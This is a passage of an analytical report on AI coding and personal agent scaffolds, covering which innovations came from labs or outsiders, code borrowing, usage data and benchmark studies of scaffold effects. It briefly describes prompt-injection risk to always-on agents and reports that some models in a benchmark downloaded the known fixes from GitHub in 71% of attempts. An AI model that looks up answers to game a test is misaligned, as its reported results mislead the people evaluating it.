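Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, in November 2025. The agent runs continuously on the user's computer, stores its memories there in plain text files, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) lists clearing inboxes, booking restaurants and checking in for flights among its uses. Steinberger said he made the prototype in an hour because he "was annoyed that it didn't exist" (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*).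 By early February 2026, OpenClaw had more than 145,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to bookmark a project or show approval.

On 15 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company to work on personal agents. OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source, with OpenAI's support. Steinberger had opened up a new use for agents as an outsider, but he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on running costs. He decided he could develop that use better inside a lab, and wrote that an agent simple enough for his mother would need "access to the very latest models and research."

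Anthropic's response is harder to trace. It knew of OpenClaw, having fallen out with Steinberger over the project's original name. *OpenClaw's ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (Vanian, 2026) reported in March that Anthropic had been adding similar features, including a tool called channels. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commented for that article. By early November, the Claude Code release notes (Anthropic, 2026) also covered scheduled tasks in the cloud and remote control of sessions. These features overlap with OpenClaw's, but Anthropic already had an agent on phones and in Slack and could have developed them independently.

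The labs' lag of a few months may also be partly due to caution. OpenClaw can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages. Security researchers consider this combination dangerous because a hidden instruction in an email could make the agent leak its owner's files. One user reported that OpenClaw sent hundreds of unwanted messages after it got access to iMessage. Steinberger could publish the program anyway and let users accept the risk. Anthropic gave Cowork an isolated environment and added protection against deletion after a user lost some files.

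Other outsiders reacted as quickly as the labs. Gavriel Cohen, who ran a marketing agency, was alarmed when OpenClaw confused one WhatsApp group with another. He spent a few days building a more secure alternative with Claude Code and released it at the end of January as NanoClaw. He and his brother have since closed the agency and started a company around NanoClaw.

### Abilities that needed a lab

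Labs gave function calling, the Model Context Protocol and computer use their present form, although outsiders had tried versions of two of them earlier.

Function calling lets a program give a model a list of available operations and receive a structured request to use one. A travel program might describe a function that looks up flights and takes two cities and a date. When a user asks for a flight, the model replies with the function's name and those three values, and the program runs the search. OpenAI released function calling in June 2023 for models it had trained to produce such requests.

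Before that, developers relied on prompts. In October 2022, researchers from Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which the model writes its reasoning and then an action as ordinary text. Scaffolds such as LangChain's used this pattern and searched the reply for the action, but the search failed if the model added a stray comment or changed the format. OpenAI's training made the same function far more reliable. This fits the theory's prediction about trained abilities, though Google's part in ReAct means that even the prompted version didn't come entirely from outside the frontier labs.

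Computer use followed a similar course. The model receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click at a certain position. The scaffold performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. A start-up published an open-source program that did this, Self-Operating Computer, in November 2023. It ran on a general-purpose OpenAI model that often misjudged where to click. Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 with a Claude model trained for it, and OpenAI released Operator three months later. Even then, computer use was slow and error-prone.

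Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, but outsiders could have written it because it required no model training. MCP reduces the number of connections developers have to write. If 10 agents each need to work with 50 services, developers have to write 500 connections. With a shared protocol, each agent and each service needs one adapter, for a total of 60. A service's adapter lists the tools the service offers. The scaffold passes that list to the model and sends the model's requests back to the adapter in a standard form.

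In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny recalls that MCP came from the same small Anthropic team as Claude Code, the desktop app and Skills. He describes most of these as odd ideas that nobody was sure would work. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's two main designers, has said he was tired of copying text back and forth between Claude's desktop app and his code editor. MCP therefore began much as user innovations do, with someone solving a problem in his own work, but he worked at a lab. That probably also helped MCP spread, because a standard is useful only if others adopt it, and Anthropic could build it into Claude at once. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and outsiders then wrote most of the adapters.

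### Claude Code's own beginnings

Claude Code came from a lab employee's experiment. Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and wrote a small chat program to learn how the company's models worked. He built it for the terminal so he wouldn't have to design an interface. He then copied a tool for running commands from an example in Anthropic's documentation, gave it to the model, and asked what music he was listening to. The model wrote a short script to query his music player. Within days, a colleague was using the prototype to write code, and about 20% of Anthropic's engineers tried it on the first day of its internal release.

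Cherny told Platformer that the coding products of the time were all editors or additions to editors. That overlooks Aider, which had run in a terminal since 2023, and several academic agents, so Anthropic wasn't the first to build a coding tool outside the editor. Its advantage was knowing where its models were heading. Cherny says that his team builds for the model it expects in six months, and that Claude Code wrote only about 10% of his code when it was publicly released in February 2025. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a second set of notes with the same title, describes slow adoption at first and rapid growth after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May.

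Few outsiders could have made that bet with the same confidence. An independent developer whose agent works badly has to decide whether to improve the scaffold, wait or give up, without knowing what the next model will do well.

### Deep research, invented several times

Some ideas were obvious enough for several groups to pursue at once. A deep-research agent searches the web, reads what it finds, uses that to search again, and after some minutes writes a report with references. Google launched a product called Deep Research in December 2024. OpenAI launched one with the same name in February 2025, and Perplexity, a search start-up, released its version later that month. OpenAI had trained a model for the task, which takes more than two months to plan and carry out, so it had almost certainly started before Google's launch.

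Developers outside the frontier labs built similar tools before OpenAI launched Deep Research. An open-source program called GPT Researcher did a simpler form of the same work in 2023, and a Stanford group published a system for writing Wikipedia-style articles in 2024. Within about a day of OpenAI's launch, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built an open-source imitation. It scored about 55% on GAIA, a test of questions that require browsing and other tools, compared with about 67% for OpenAI's agent. But the imitation ran on a different OpenAI model, so it copied only the scaffold.

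### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Two programs from the spring of 2023 are a good test of how much being first matters. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published Auto-GPT at the end of March, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published BabyAGI a few days later. Both developers promised an agent that would pursue a goal by itself. Auto-GPT passed 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks.

BabyAGI was a short script built around a list of tasks. It sent the first task to a model, used a second prompt to turn the result into new tasks, used a third to reorder the list, and then started again. The original version had no tools, so it could write about a task but not carry it out. Auto-GPT could search the web, read and write files, and run code. On each turn, the model had to write its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and the next command.

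Neither worked well. Users reported that Auto-GPT repeated the same steps, lost track of its goal and ran up bills. This was partly due to its design, since a program given a vague goal and no way to check its progress could generate tasks indefinitely. The models of 2023 were also too weak to make good use of such loops.

Like these programs, later agents run in a loop, have access to files and keep a list of tasks. They differ in how they store information and determine when to stop. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI kept memories in databases that retrieved text by similarity in meaning, though Auto-GPT's developers removed this feature later in 2023. Claude Code and Codex keep notes in ordinary files. Their users tend to give them a limited task with tests, so the agent can check whether it has succeeded.

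There is little evidence that the later products took anything directly from Auto-GPT. ReAct had described a loop of reasoning and action five months earlier, and Cherny traces Claude Code's first tool to Anthropic's documentation. Auto-GPT clearly showed a large audience what an agent might be. That may have drawn developers and money into the field, but it didn't produce a capable agent in 2023.

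### The lags side by side

The table shows the number of months from the first public version to the first comparable lab product. "Acknowledged" means the lab has named the source or described the users' habit. "Likely" means there is some evidence besides the dates, and "earlier only" means there is little or none.

| Workflow | First public version | First lab product | Lag in months | Evidence of influence |
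|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph loop | Huntley's post, July 2025 | Anthropic's plugin, December 2025 | 5 | Acknowledged |
| Ralph loop, at OpenAI | Huntley's post, July 2025 | Codex /goal, April 2026 | 9 | Likely |
| Task tracker for agents | Beads, October 2025 | Claude Code Tasks, January 2026 | 3 | Likely; Yegge reports a deleted credit |
| "Plan, but don't code yet" | Prompts, early 2025 | Plan mode, 2025 | Under 12 | Acknowledged; some users were staff |
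| Project notes for the agent | Cursor's rules file, 2024 | CLAUDE.md, February 2025 | Under 14 | Acknowledged, but to Anthropic's staff |
| Coding agent for other work | Uses of Claude Code, 2025 | Cowork, January 2026 | Under 12 | Acknowledged |
| Always-on personal agent | OpenClaw, November 2025 | Anthropic's channels, March 2026 | 4 | Earlier only; OpenAI hired its creator |
| Tool requests | ReAct, October 2022 | OpenAI's function calling, June 2023 | 8 | Earlier only |
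| Control of a computer screen | Self-Operating Computer, November 2023 | Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 | 11 | Earlier only |
| Shared protocol for tools | MCP, November 2024 | The same | 0 | Lab first; rivals adopted it |
| Deep research | GPT Researcher, 2023 | Google's Deep Research, December 2024 | 12 to 23 | Earlier only |
| Self-directed agent with files | Auto-GPT, March 2023 | Claude Code, February 2025 | 23 | Earlier only |

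Several of these numbers depend on what counts as comparable. In July 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users a tool that wrote code, ran it and tried again after an error. If that counts as a self-directed agent, the lag behind Auto-GPT falls from 23 months to four.

The lags look shorter for recent workflows, which would fit the idea that coding agents help labs copy faster, but the table's cutoff date would produce the same pattern even if labs were no faster than before. A workflow from late 2025 can appear only if a lab had built a version of it by late 2026, so any that labs will take up in 2028 are missing, while slow cases from 2023 have had time to show up.

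### What such cases cannot show

People remember these workflows because they succeeded, so the table has the same weakness as von Hippel's early list of important innovations. OpenClaw was Steinberger's 44th AI-related project by Roytburg's count, and the others would not appear in any such table. The labs' failures are even harder to see, since most are never released. Cherny says about half of his ideas are bad.

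The outsiders were also far from typical users. Steinberger had spent 13 years building a software company whose reported sale was worth €100 million. Heitzeberg's *Beyond Instructions* notes that Yegge worked at Amazon and Google and led engineering at Sourcegraph. Huntley talks in his interview about tuning a scaffold in an office and comparing notes with a competitor, although VentureBeat presents him as a programmer who had taken up goat farming in rural Australia. All three look like lead users in von Hippel's sense. People also move in and out of the labs. Steinberger went to OpenAI, and Cherny once left Anthropic for Cursor and came back two weeks later.

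Even when a lab acknowledges an influence, it might have built the same thing anyway. Anthropic's plugin would be unlikely to exist without Huntley, since it is named after his technique. Claude Code's goal command might well exist without him, because anyone who watches an agent stop halfway through a long job will want a way to keep it going. The dates don't show whether Huntley brought that command forward by a year, which would have affected the pace a great deal, or by a week, which would hardly have affected it.

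None of these accounts includes an estimate of how often users come first. Riggs and von Hippel calculated their shares for scientific instruments from a defined sample of improvements, and a figure for agents would need one too. A researcher could take every change to Claude Code and Codex over a year, look for the earliest public version of each, and grade the evidence of influence. The result would depend heavily on which changes counted. Claude Code's release notes for 30 October to 10 November 2026 list more than a hundred changes, mostly to things such as permissions, billing, warnings and sign-in. Labs would probably come first in nearly all of those, and counting each one equally with the Ralph loop would make outsiders look almost irrelevant.

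## What source code and usage data show about who copies whom

Developers who borrow from another project often leave evidence in their code. They copy exact names and file formats so that the two programs can work together, and some credit the source of an idea in comments. This evidence doesn't depend on what people remember.

Barbaste and colleagues read about four million lines of code from eleven coding scaffolds as they stood in July 2026, but did not run the agents on any tasks. They chose the scaffolds for variety rather than at random. Four come from companies that train their own models: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe. The other seven are OpenHands, Aider, mini-SWE-agent, OpenClaw, Hermes (from the start-up Nous Research), OpenCode (from the company Anomaly) and Pi, a deliberately small scaffold by the developer M. Zechner.

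An April edition of the study covered eight of the eleven scaffolds, all but Hermes, OpenCode and Pi. The researchers kept their April copies, so they could see what changed in about 90 days. But their only copy of Claude Code was an unofficial one that began circulating in March 2026. The comparison over time therefore covers only seven scaffolds, and it can't show anything that Claude Code borrowed after March.

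### Similar designs and copied ones

Two scaffolds can look alike without either team having seen the other's work. Rombaut compared 13 open-source coding agents on 12 features and found them most alike where outside constraints leave little choice. For example, every agent that lets the model act for itself can read, search, edit and run code, because programming requires all four. The agents differed more on questions with no settled answer, such as how to shorten a long conversation, for which they used seven methods. Rombaut also identified five basic kinds of loop, and 11 of the 13 agents combined at least two.

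Prompts converge in the same way. Six of the scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues read have prompts with similar but not identical instructions not to do more than the user asked. The developers had probably all seen models add things nobody wanted.

Matching names are better evidence of copying than similar features. Besides the stop hook that the Ralph plugin uses, Claude Code has hooks that run scripts at other points, such as just before the model uses a tool. Codex now has hooks too, and nine of its event names, including PreToolUse and UserPromptSubmit, match Claude Code's almost exactly. Two teams could easily both decide to run a script before each tool call, but they would be unlikely to choose nearly the same nine names by chance.

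Code comments can show a longer chain of borrowing. To edit a file, a model often quotes the old text and supplies the new text. If it quotes four spaces where the file has a tab, an exact search fails. OpenCode then tries looser searches, with nine stages in all, and its comments credit Google's Gemini CLI and Cline, a start-up's coding agent. Hermes has its own nine-step search, with a comment naming OpenCode as the inspiration. Some of Google's work may therefore have reached Hermes through OpenCode.

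### The borrowings by direction

The table counts a borrowing where Barbaste and colleagues report code ported from another scaffold, a credit in a comment, or a copied name, format or wording. It leaves out mere resemblance, such as OpenHands and Claude Code both putting the unchanging part of the prompt first so that the model's provider can reuse earlier processing. The researchers call this an independent invention in one passage and an adoption in another.

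| Direction | Borrowings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lab to lab | Codex uses Claude Code's hook names and accepts its plugin format | 2 |
| Lab to community | OpenHands reads Claude Code's plugin format and has an editing tool ported from Gemini; OpenCode searches Claude Code's skills folder, keeps wording from an early Claude Code prompt, ports Codex's patch format and credits Gemini CLI for its text search; Hermes credits Codex for its approval check | 7 |
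| Community to lab | None | 0 |
| Community to community | OpenCode credits Cline for its text search; Hermes credits OpenCode for its text search, OpenClaw for a prompt that coordinates sub-agents, and Goose for hints about a project's files | 4 |

Nine of the 13 borrowings came from labs, including five from Claude Code. This is good evidence that outsiders now copy the labs' scaffolds, which no one would expect from the histories of Ralph and Beads. Cases beyond the eleven also fit, such as Alibaba's adaptation of Gemini CLI. After Claude Code's source became public, a community project called Claw Code reimplemented its design and collected about 100,000 stars within days.

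The zero is much weaker evidence, because the method misses at least one case. Anthropic's Ralph plugin names the outside technique it implements, but it is an add-on and is not on the researchers' list of borrowings. They could also miss an idea that an engineer read about in a blog post and then wrote from scratch.

The count also depends on whether programmers credit what they borrow. OpenCode and Hermes did the borrowing in nine of the 13 cases, and six of those nine are known from credits in the code. A lab's programmers might borrow just as often without recording it.

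Developers also have more reason to make their products compatible with larger ones. A small project gains many potential users by reading Claude Code's files, whereas Anthropic would gain few by reading a small project's. Labs can have the same motive for copying each other. Codex has a tool that imports a user's saved Claude Code sessions and offers to convert the settings, which makes switching easier. Copied formats therefore show whose users were worth attracting, but not who had the idea. Hooks, for example, existed in web frameworks and build tools decades before any coding agent.

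The table excludes context files because so many scaffolds share them. Hermes and OpenCode read Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, and Hermes and OpenHands read Cursor's rules file. Including these would add two borrowings from a lab and two from a start-up. They would not fill the empty row because all four were made by community scaffolds.

The "community" projects in this count also come mostly from companies. OpenHands, OpenCode, Hermes and Cline each have a company behind them, and the payments company Block developed Goose before donating it to a foundation. The count therefore provides almost no evidence of how often anyone copies hobbyists.

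### How quickly features spread

Barbaste and colleagues list five features that became more common between April and July, and conclude that a scaffold's features now stay distinctive for only weeks. But some of the increase comes from three scaffolds added in the July edition, so the last column counts only the eight scaffolds in both editions.

| Feature | April, of eight | July, of eleven | July, of the same eight |
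|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only planning mode | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Tool descriptions loaded only when needed | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A model that reviews risky actions | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Parallel tool calls only where safe | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Saved copies of files for undoing a turn | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Among the same eight, planning mode gained two adopters, three other features gained one each, and undo gained none. The apparent rise in undo comes entirely from OpenCode and Hermes, which may have had it before April.

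All the new adopters in the last column are companies that train models. Codex, for example, began loading tool descriptions on demand and using a model to review risky actions, both of which Claude Code already did. So over this quarter, the features that visibly spread among the eight mostly went from one lab to another.

The speed of copying is harder to judge. Two readings 90 days apart show that a product added a feature between them, but the delay should be counted from when the feature first appeared in any product. Claude Code had a planning mode in 2025, so a company that added one in spring 2026 was several months behind. Some apparent changes may also be corrected errors, since the July edition fixes several mistakes in the April one.

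### Why none of the eleven uses LangChain

None of the eleven scaffolds runs its agent on a general agent framework. Barbaste and colleagues searched the code and the lists of required libraries for LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and about a dozen others. Google's Gemini CLI doesn't use either of the company's own frameworks.

Two tools come close to being built on an outside framework. Aider's help command can install LlamaIndex, a framework for searching documents, to search Aider's own manual. OpenCode calls models through a library from the software company Vercel, but its developers wrote the agent loop themselves. The check did not cover code that plugins load during a run, so some tools may use a framework that way.

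They think developers avoid frameworks to keep the agent easy to inspect. If an agent damages a file, its developer needs to see exactly what the model received, and a framework can hide that behind several layers of code. Anthropic's engineers had given the same warning in December 2024. The basic loop is also short enough that a framework saves little work.

LangChain's code therefore played no direct part in these eleven agents, although it is one of the best-known projects in the field. Its ideas may have influenced them, since a developer can learn from a library and then write something simpler. Coding scaffolds have also influenced LangChain recently. Its makers built their own scaffold, Deep Agents, with skills, context files and sub-agents, all of which the coding scaffolds already had.

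The finding also covers an unusual group, companies that compete on the quality of their coding agents and so have good reason to write every part themselves. A firm that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its documents has much less reason to do so and may prefer to import existing code.

### Attention and use

Two studies of public repositories compare how much attention frameworks receive with how much developers use them. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,575 GitHub projects whose name or description mentioned agents along with "AI", "LLM" or "assistant". Each project had more than ten stars and had been copied by other users. The study counted the frameworks that developers had listed as topics, then checked the projects' lists of required libraries.

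Zhang and colleagues instead measured the number of code contributors per 1,000 stars for their 15 frameworks. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from Wang and colleagues and run to July 2025, and the last comes from Zhang and colleagues and runs to March 2026.

| Framework | Stars | Projects using it, of 1,575 | All dependent projects on GitHub | Contributors per 1,000 stars |
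|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 119,000 | 105 | 272,000 | 41.2 |
| LangGraph | 20,600 | 26 | 33,400 | 22–23 |
| AutoGen | 51,400 | 22 | 3,900 | 14–16 |
| CrewAI | 40,000 | 19 | 17,200 | 14–16 |
| MetaGPT | 59,200 | 2 | 119 | 3.9 |

MetaGPT, which simulates a software company staffed by agents, has the widest gap between stars and dependent projects. LangChain had about twice as many stars as MetaGPT but more than 2,000 times as many dependent projects. Wang and colleagues also give MetaGPT's stars as 48,700 in their text, perhaps from an earlier date, but the gap is very large with either figure. They suggest that MetaGPT was mainly a demonstration. The counts of dependent projects leave out people who run MetaGPT without importing it into their own code, so it probably had more users than the table suggests.

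The sample of 1,575 projects is less informative lower down the list, where a difference between two projects and five could easily be chance. It also looks doubtful that 96% of the most-starred quarter of projects combine two or more frameworks, one of the headline results Wang and colleagues report. That would be about 380 projects, but their counts for all ten leading frameworks add up to only 199.

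Stars can also come from a brief burst of excitement. Auto-GPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 alone. Zhang and colleagues marked a star as suspicious if it met at least two of three conditions: the account that gave it was no more than a week old, the account's profile was empty, or the project received 50 or more stars in the same hour. By this rule, 16.8% of Auto-GPT's stars were suspicious, as were 27.7% of those for Langflow, a visual tool for building agents. These figures don't prove that anyone bought stars, because a project that suddenly becomes popular would also meet the third condition.

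Auto-GPT had 1,716 contributors, more than any of the other frameworks except LangChain, though about two-thirds of its early contributors had not returned a year later. It had only 9.4 contributors per 1,000 stars, but dividing by stars makes any project that becomes famous look worse.

Zhang and colleagues found 590 people who had contributed to frameworks from more than one organisation, and over 80% of those had worked on LangChain. Some of them may have carried ideas from one project to another, which may not show up as copied code.

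### How much agent work runs through community scaffolds

The best public figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from many applications to many companies' models. It counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In March 2026, OpenClaw ranked first in the daily list of OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* (2026), with 671 billion tokens. Kilo Code, an open-source coding agent, had 176 billion, and Claude Code had 65.6 billion. Claude Code was the only scaffold from a frontier lab in the top 20, and it accounted for about 6% of the group's tokens.

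Hermes soon overtook OpenClaw. Captain Jack Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* recorded the same ranking on 26 May. OpenClaw had fallen to 154 billion tokens a day, while Hermes had risen from 12.6 billion to 629 billion, a fiftyfold increase in about two months. Users of community scaffolds on this service seem ready to switch between them, so the main threat to a scaffold may come from other projects outside the labs before any lab copies it.

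Claude Code's usage grew too. The list of most popular applications, which covers a longer period, showed it at 1.57 trillion tokens in March. A copy of OpenRouter's list from late August, hosted on another site, shows 12.9 trillion for Claude Code and 46.9 trillion for Hermes.

EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that accounts classified as agentic produced 76% of OpenRouter's 790 trillion tokens in October, up from 8% a year earlier.

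This evidence doesn't show the community's share of all agent work. The application ranking includes only public applications that agree to tracking, and *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, says its data exclude, among other things, company use, models on people's own machines and closed internal systems. The most serious gap is that people who use Claude Code with an Anthropic subscription, or Codex with an OpenAI one, normally connect straight to the lab, so their requests never reach OpenRouter. People choose a service like OpenRouter largely because they want to switch between models, which is also a reason to prefer a community scaffold. The ranking therefore exaggerates the community's share, and correcting it would require the labs' own figures.

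Token counts are also a poor measure of work done. Because a scaffold resends the whole conversation at each step, the total grows much faster than the conversation does. Suppose each step adds 10,000 tokens. After ten steps the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 550,000 in total (10,000, then 20,000, and so on up to 100,000). A scaffold that capped the conversation at 30,000 tokens would send 270,000 over the same ten steps, so a ranking by tokens would place it below the more wasteful scaffold.

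OpenClaw led the token ranking in March, but Amplifying's *OpenClaw* page shows no detected code changes from it. The page is part of an index of 44 agents, which tracks only changes on public GitHub that an agent demonstrably produced. Much of OpenClaw's work is messages and errands, which the index doesn't cover. Barbaste and colleagues also found that OpenClaw hands programming to other agents, which would get the credit for the code.

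Even the labs' own usage records might be inaccurate. When someone uses Pi with a Claude subscription, Pi identifies itself to Anthropic as Claude Code and uses the same prompt opening and tool names. Unless Anthropic can detect this, it will count some Pi usage as Claude Code usage.

### A fair count of who was first

An unbiased count would have to start from both lab releases and community projects. Starting from the labs' release notes can show how often an outsider had a feature earlier, but it misses everything outsiders built that no lab adopted. Starting from community projects misses lab features that have no community counterpart. The two approaches can also give very different answers that are both correct. Suppose that 40 of 100 new functions in lab products had an earlier public version outside, and that outsiders published 1,000 new functions in the same period. Outsiders were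 first with 40% of what the labs released, but only 4% of outsiders' functions reached a lab's product.

Researchers could sample community projects at random from all the agent repositories created on GitHub in a given quarter, including those soon abandoned. They could also sample changes at random from the release notes of every lab agent. They should follow both samples for the same period, perhaps two years, so that slow adoptions have time to appear.

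The researchers should also separate types of change, as Riggs and von Hippel did, so that billing fixes don't obscure the rest. Estimating a share to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 96 cases of each type, or nearly 300 cases for three types. Riggs and von Hippel attributed 82% of new instrument functions to users, but they had only 17 cases, so the margin of error is about 18 points.

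Two people should decide independently, without seeing the dates, whether an earlier function is the same as a later one. Otherwise, anyone who expects outsiders to be first will tend to accept loose matches that support that view. The sample should also reach beyond programming, because Barbaste and colleagues studied little else and user-innovation theory predicts only a small lead for outsiders there.

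Public records would still leave out a lab's internal work, such as Anthropic's work on the Ralph plugin before its release. The researchers would need the dates of the first internal versions, which only the labs can supply, and would have to ask the engineers where they got each idea.

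## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

A workflow can be the first of its kind, or the most copied, without making agents more capable. Comparing one model's scores in different scaffolds measures the scaffold gain, but scores also vary by chance because models generate text partly at random. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, mostly on SWE-bench Verified. They repeated many of the runs to measure how much scores vary when nothing changes. A scaffold effect has to be larger than that variation to be distinguishable from chance. They cite an earlier study in which ten reruns of one unchanged agent gave scores up to 6 points apart. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code for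 its scaffold, which could easily be due to chance unless the figure comes from many runs.

Liu and Han also had to stop the agents from looking up the answers. The fixes for these tasks are on GitHub, and in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the fix in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut the agents off from everything except the model.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

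Liu and Han used two sets of tasks, the 45 hardest and a larger set of 445. On the 45 hardest, two runs of the same agent typically had different outcomes on about six tasks, or 13%. The figure was also 13% when the two runs used the same model in different scaffolds, but it doubled to 26% when they used different models.

A paired test uses only the tasks on which two runs disagree. If the scaffolds are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. With six disagreements, the chance that all six favour the same scaffold is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, just below the usual 5% threshold for significance. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to one is 22%, so only a six-to-zero split is significant. On 45 tasks, that is a gap of 13 points. With five disagreements, even a five-to-zero split isn't significant, since chance alone would produce one 6.3% of the time.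 This is why, by Liu and Han's calculation, a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

With 445 tasks, the same rate of disagreement gives about 58 tasks that only one scaffold solves. If chance alone decides which scaffold solves each of them, one scaffold's lead over the other has a standard deviation of √58, or about 7.6 tasks, which is 1.7 percentage points. A real difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, or 4.8 points, to be detected four times in five. Liu and Han give a figure of about 5 points.

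Even with that many tasks, a single run can mislead about the effect of the scaffold. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run on the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

### Studies that find small effects

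No scaffold consistently scored highest in Liu and Han's study. On the 45 hard tasks, each of the three scaffolds had the highest score with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for the highest with the seventh. Claude Code has dozens of tools and mini-SWE-agent has only a command line, but their scores differed by an average of 0.2 points (90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2) across the four models that were also run on the larger set.

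Liu and Han also changed Claude Code while keeping the model, Claude Opus 5. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line, or going back to a release from a year earlier each left the score within one task of the original on the hard set. They say 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but a year of work on the scaffold clearly didn't make a large difference.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold, Qwen Code, which is Alibaba's adaptation of Gemini CLI. Each release ran twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, always with the same Qwen model. The releases solved 30.5% of tasks on average, with no significant trend from earlier to later ones. Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest releases scored highest.

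Some of those ups and downs were probably real. Repeated attempts agreed 87.7% of the time, which implies that chance alone would give a release's score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Thirty-five equally good releases would then mostly score between 25% and 36%. Some releases apparently raised the score and others lowered it, with no overall progress on this test. The developers may also have been working on things the test doesn't measure, such as translating the interface.

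*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three community scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The task explained 31.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold 0.36%. None of these explained the remaining 65%, which was variation between attempts.

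The 0.29% figure understates how much scaffolds matter. When each outcome is a pass or a fail, even a useful improvement explains very little of the variance. Inkling's solve rate was 7.5 percentage points higher in OpenCode than in Pi, a difference many users would care about, yet it accounts for only about 1.3% of the variance in those two sets of results. Comparing the scaffold's share of the variance with the model's is more informative. The model explained about nine times as much as the scaffold, although the three models were fairly close in ability.

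In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, checked whether its simple scaffolds had led it to underestimate what models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. One of its scaffolds, ReAct, is a plain loop. The other, Triframe, uses copies of the model to give advice, propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated action.

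METR compared Claude Code with its own ReAct scaffold, running Claude Opus 4.5 in both, and Codex with its own Triframe scaffold, running GPT-5 in both. When it repeatedly resampled the results at random, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither product was significantly better or worse than METR's scaffold. METR's researcher points out that people usually supervise these products, whereas the test ran them unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

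*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, using two models on 50 command-line tasks. The scaffolds' scores differed by 0 to 8 points, but with so few tasks the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find and fix deliberate slowdowns in software made up of many small services. It ran three models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands), three times each, on 65 tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 3.3 points on average, which was not significant, while the best and worst models differed by 12.7. Relying on one run is risky, since OpenCode with GLM-5.2 scored 46.6, 34.8 and 39.3 across its three runs.

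### Studies that find large effects

Other researchers have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *How good is your harness?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, analysed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, to separate the contributions of models and scaffolds. Picking the best scaffold improved scores about as much as picking the best model.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents from applicants. An automatic check gave partial credit for each part of the job. The best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models and 39.2 points apart for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B.

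*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) tested OpenClaw and six other general-purpose scaffolds on 350 software faults. Each scaffold ran three times with each of three models, so chance has less influence on these results than on most. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was about 10 points with two of the models and 24.3 with the third, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-flash. Hermes came first with all three models, which is the clearest sign in these studies that one scaffold is generally better.

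The best-known case comes from the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in standard scaffolds. The team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes a test in which agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, tried the same model in Claude Code and got 78%, which the team confirmed. That 36-point gap is too large to be chance, even on a small test. Carlini had also spotted problems with the grading, and when the team corrected them, the Claude Code score rose to 95%.

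### Why the results disagree

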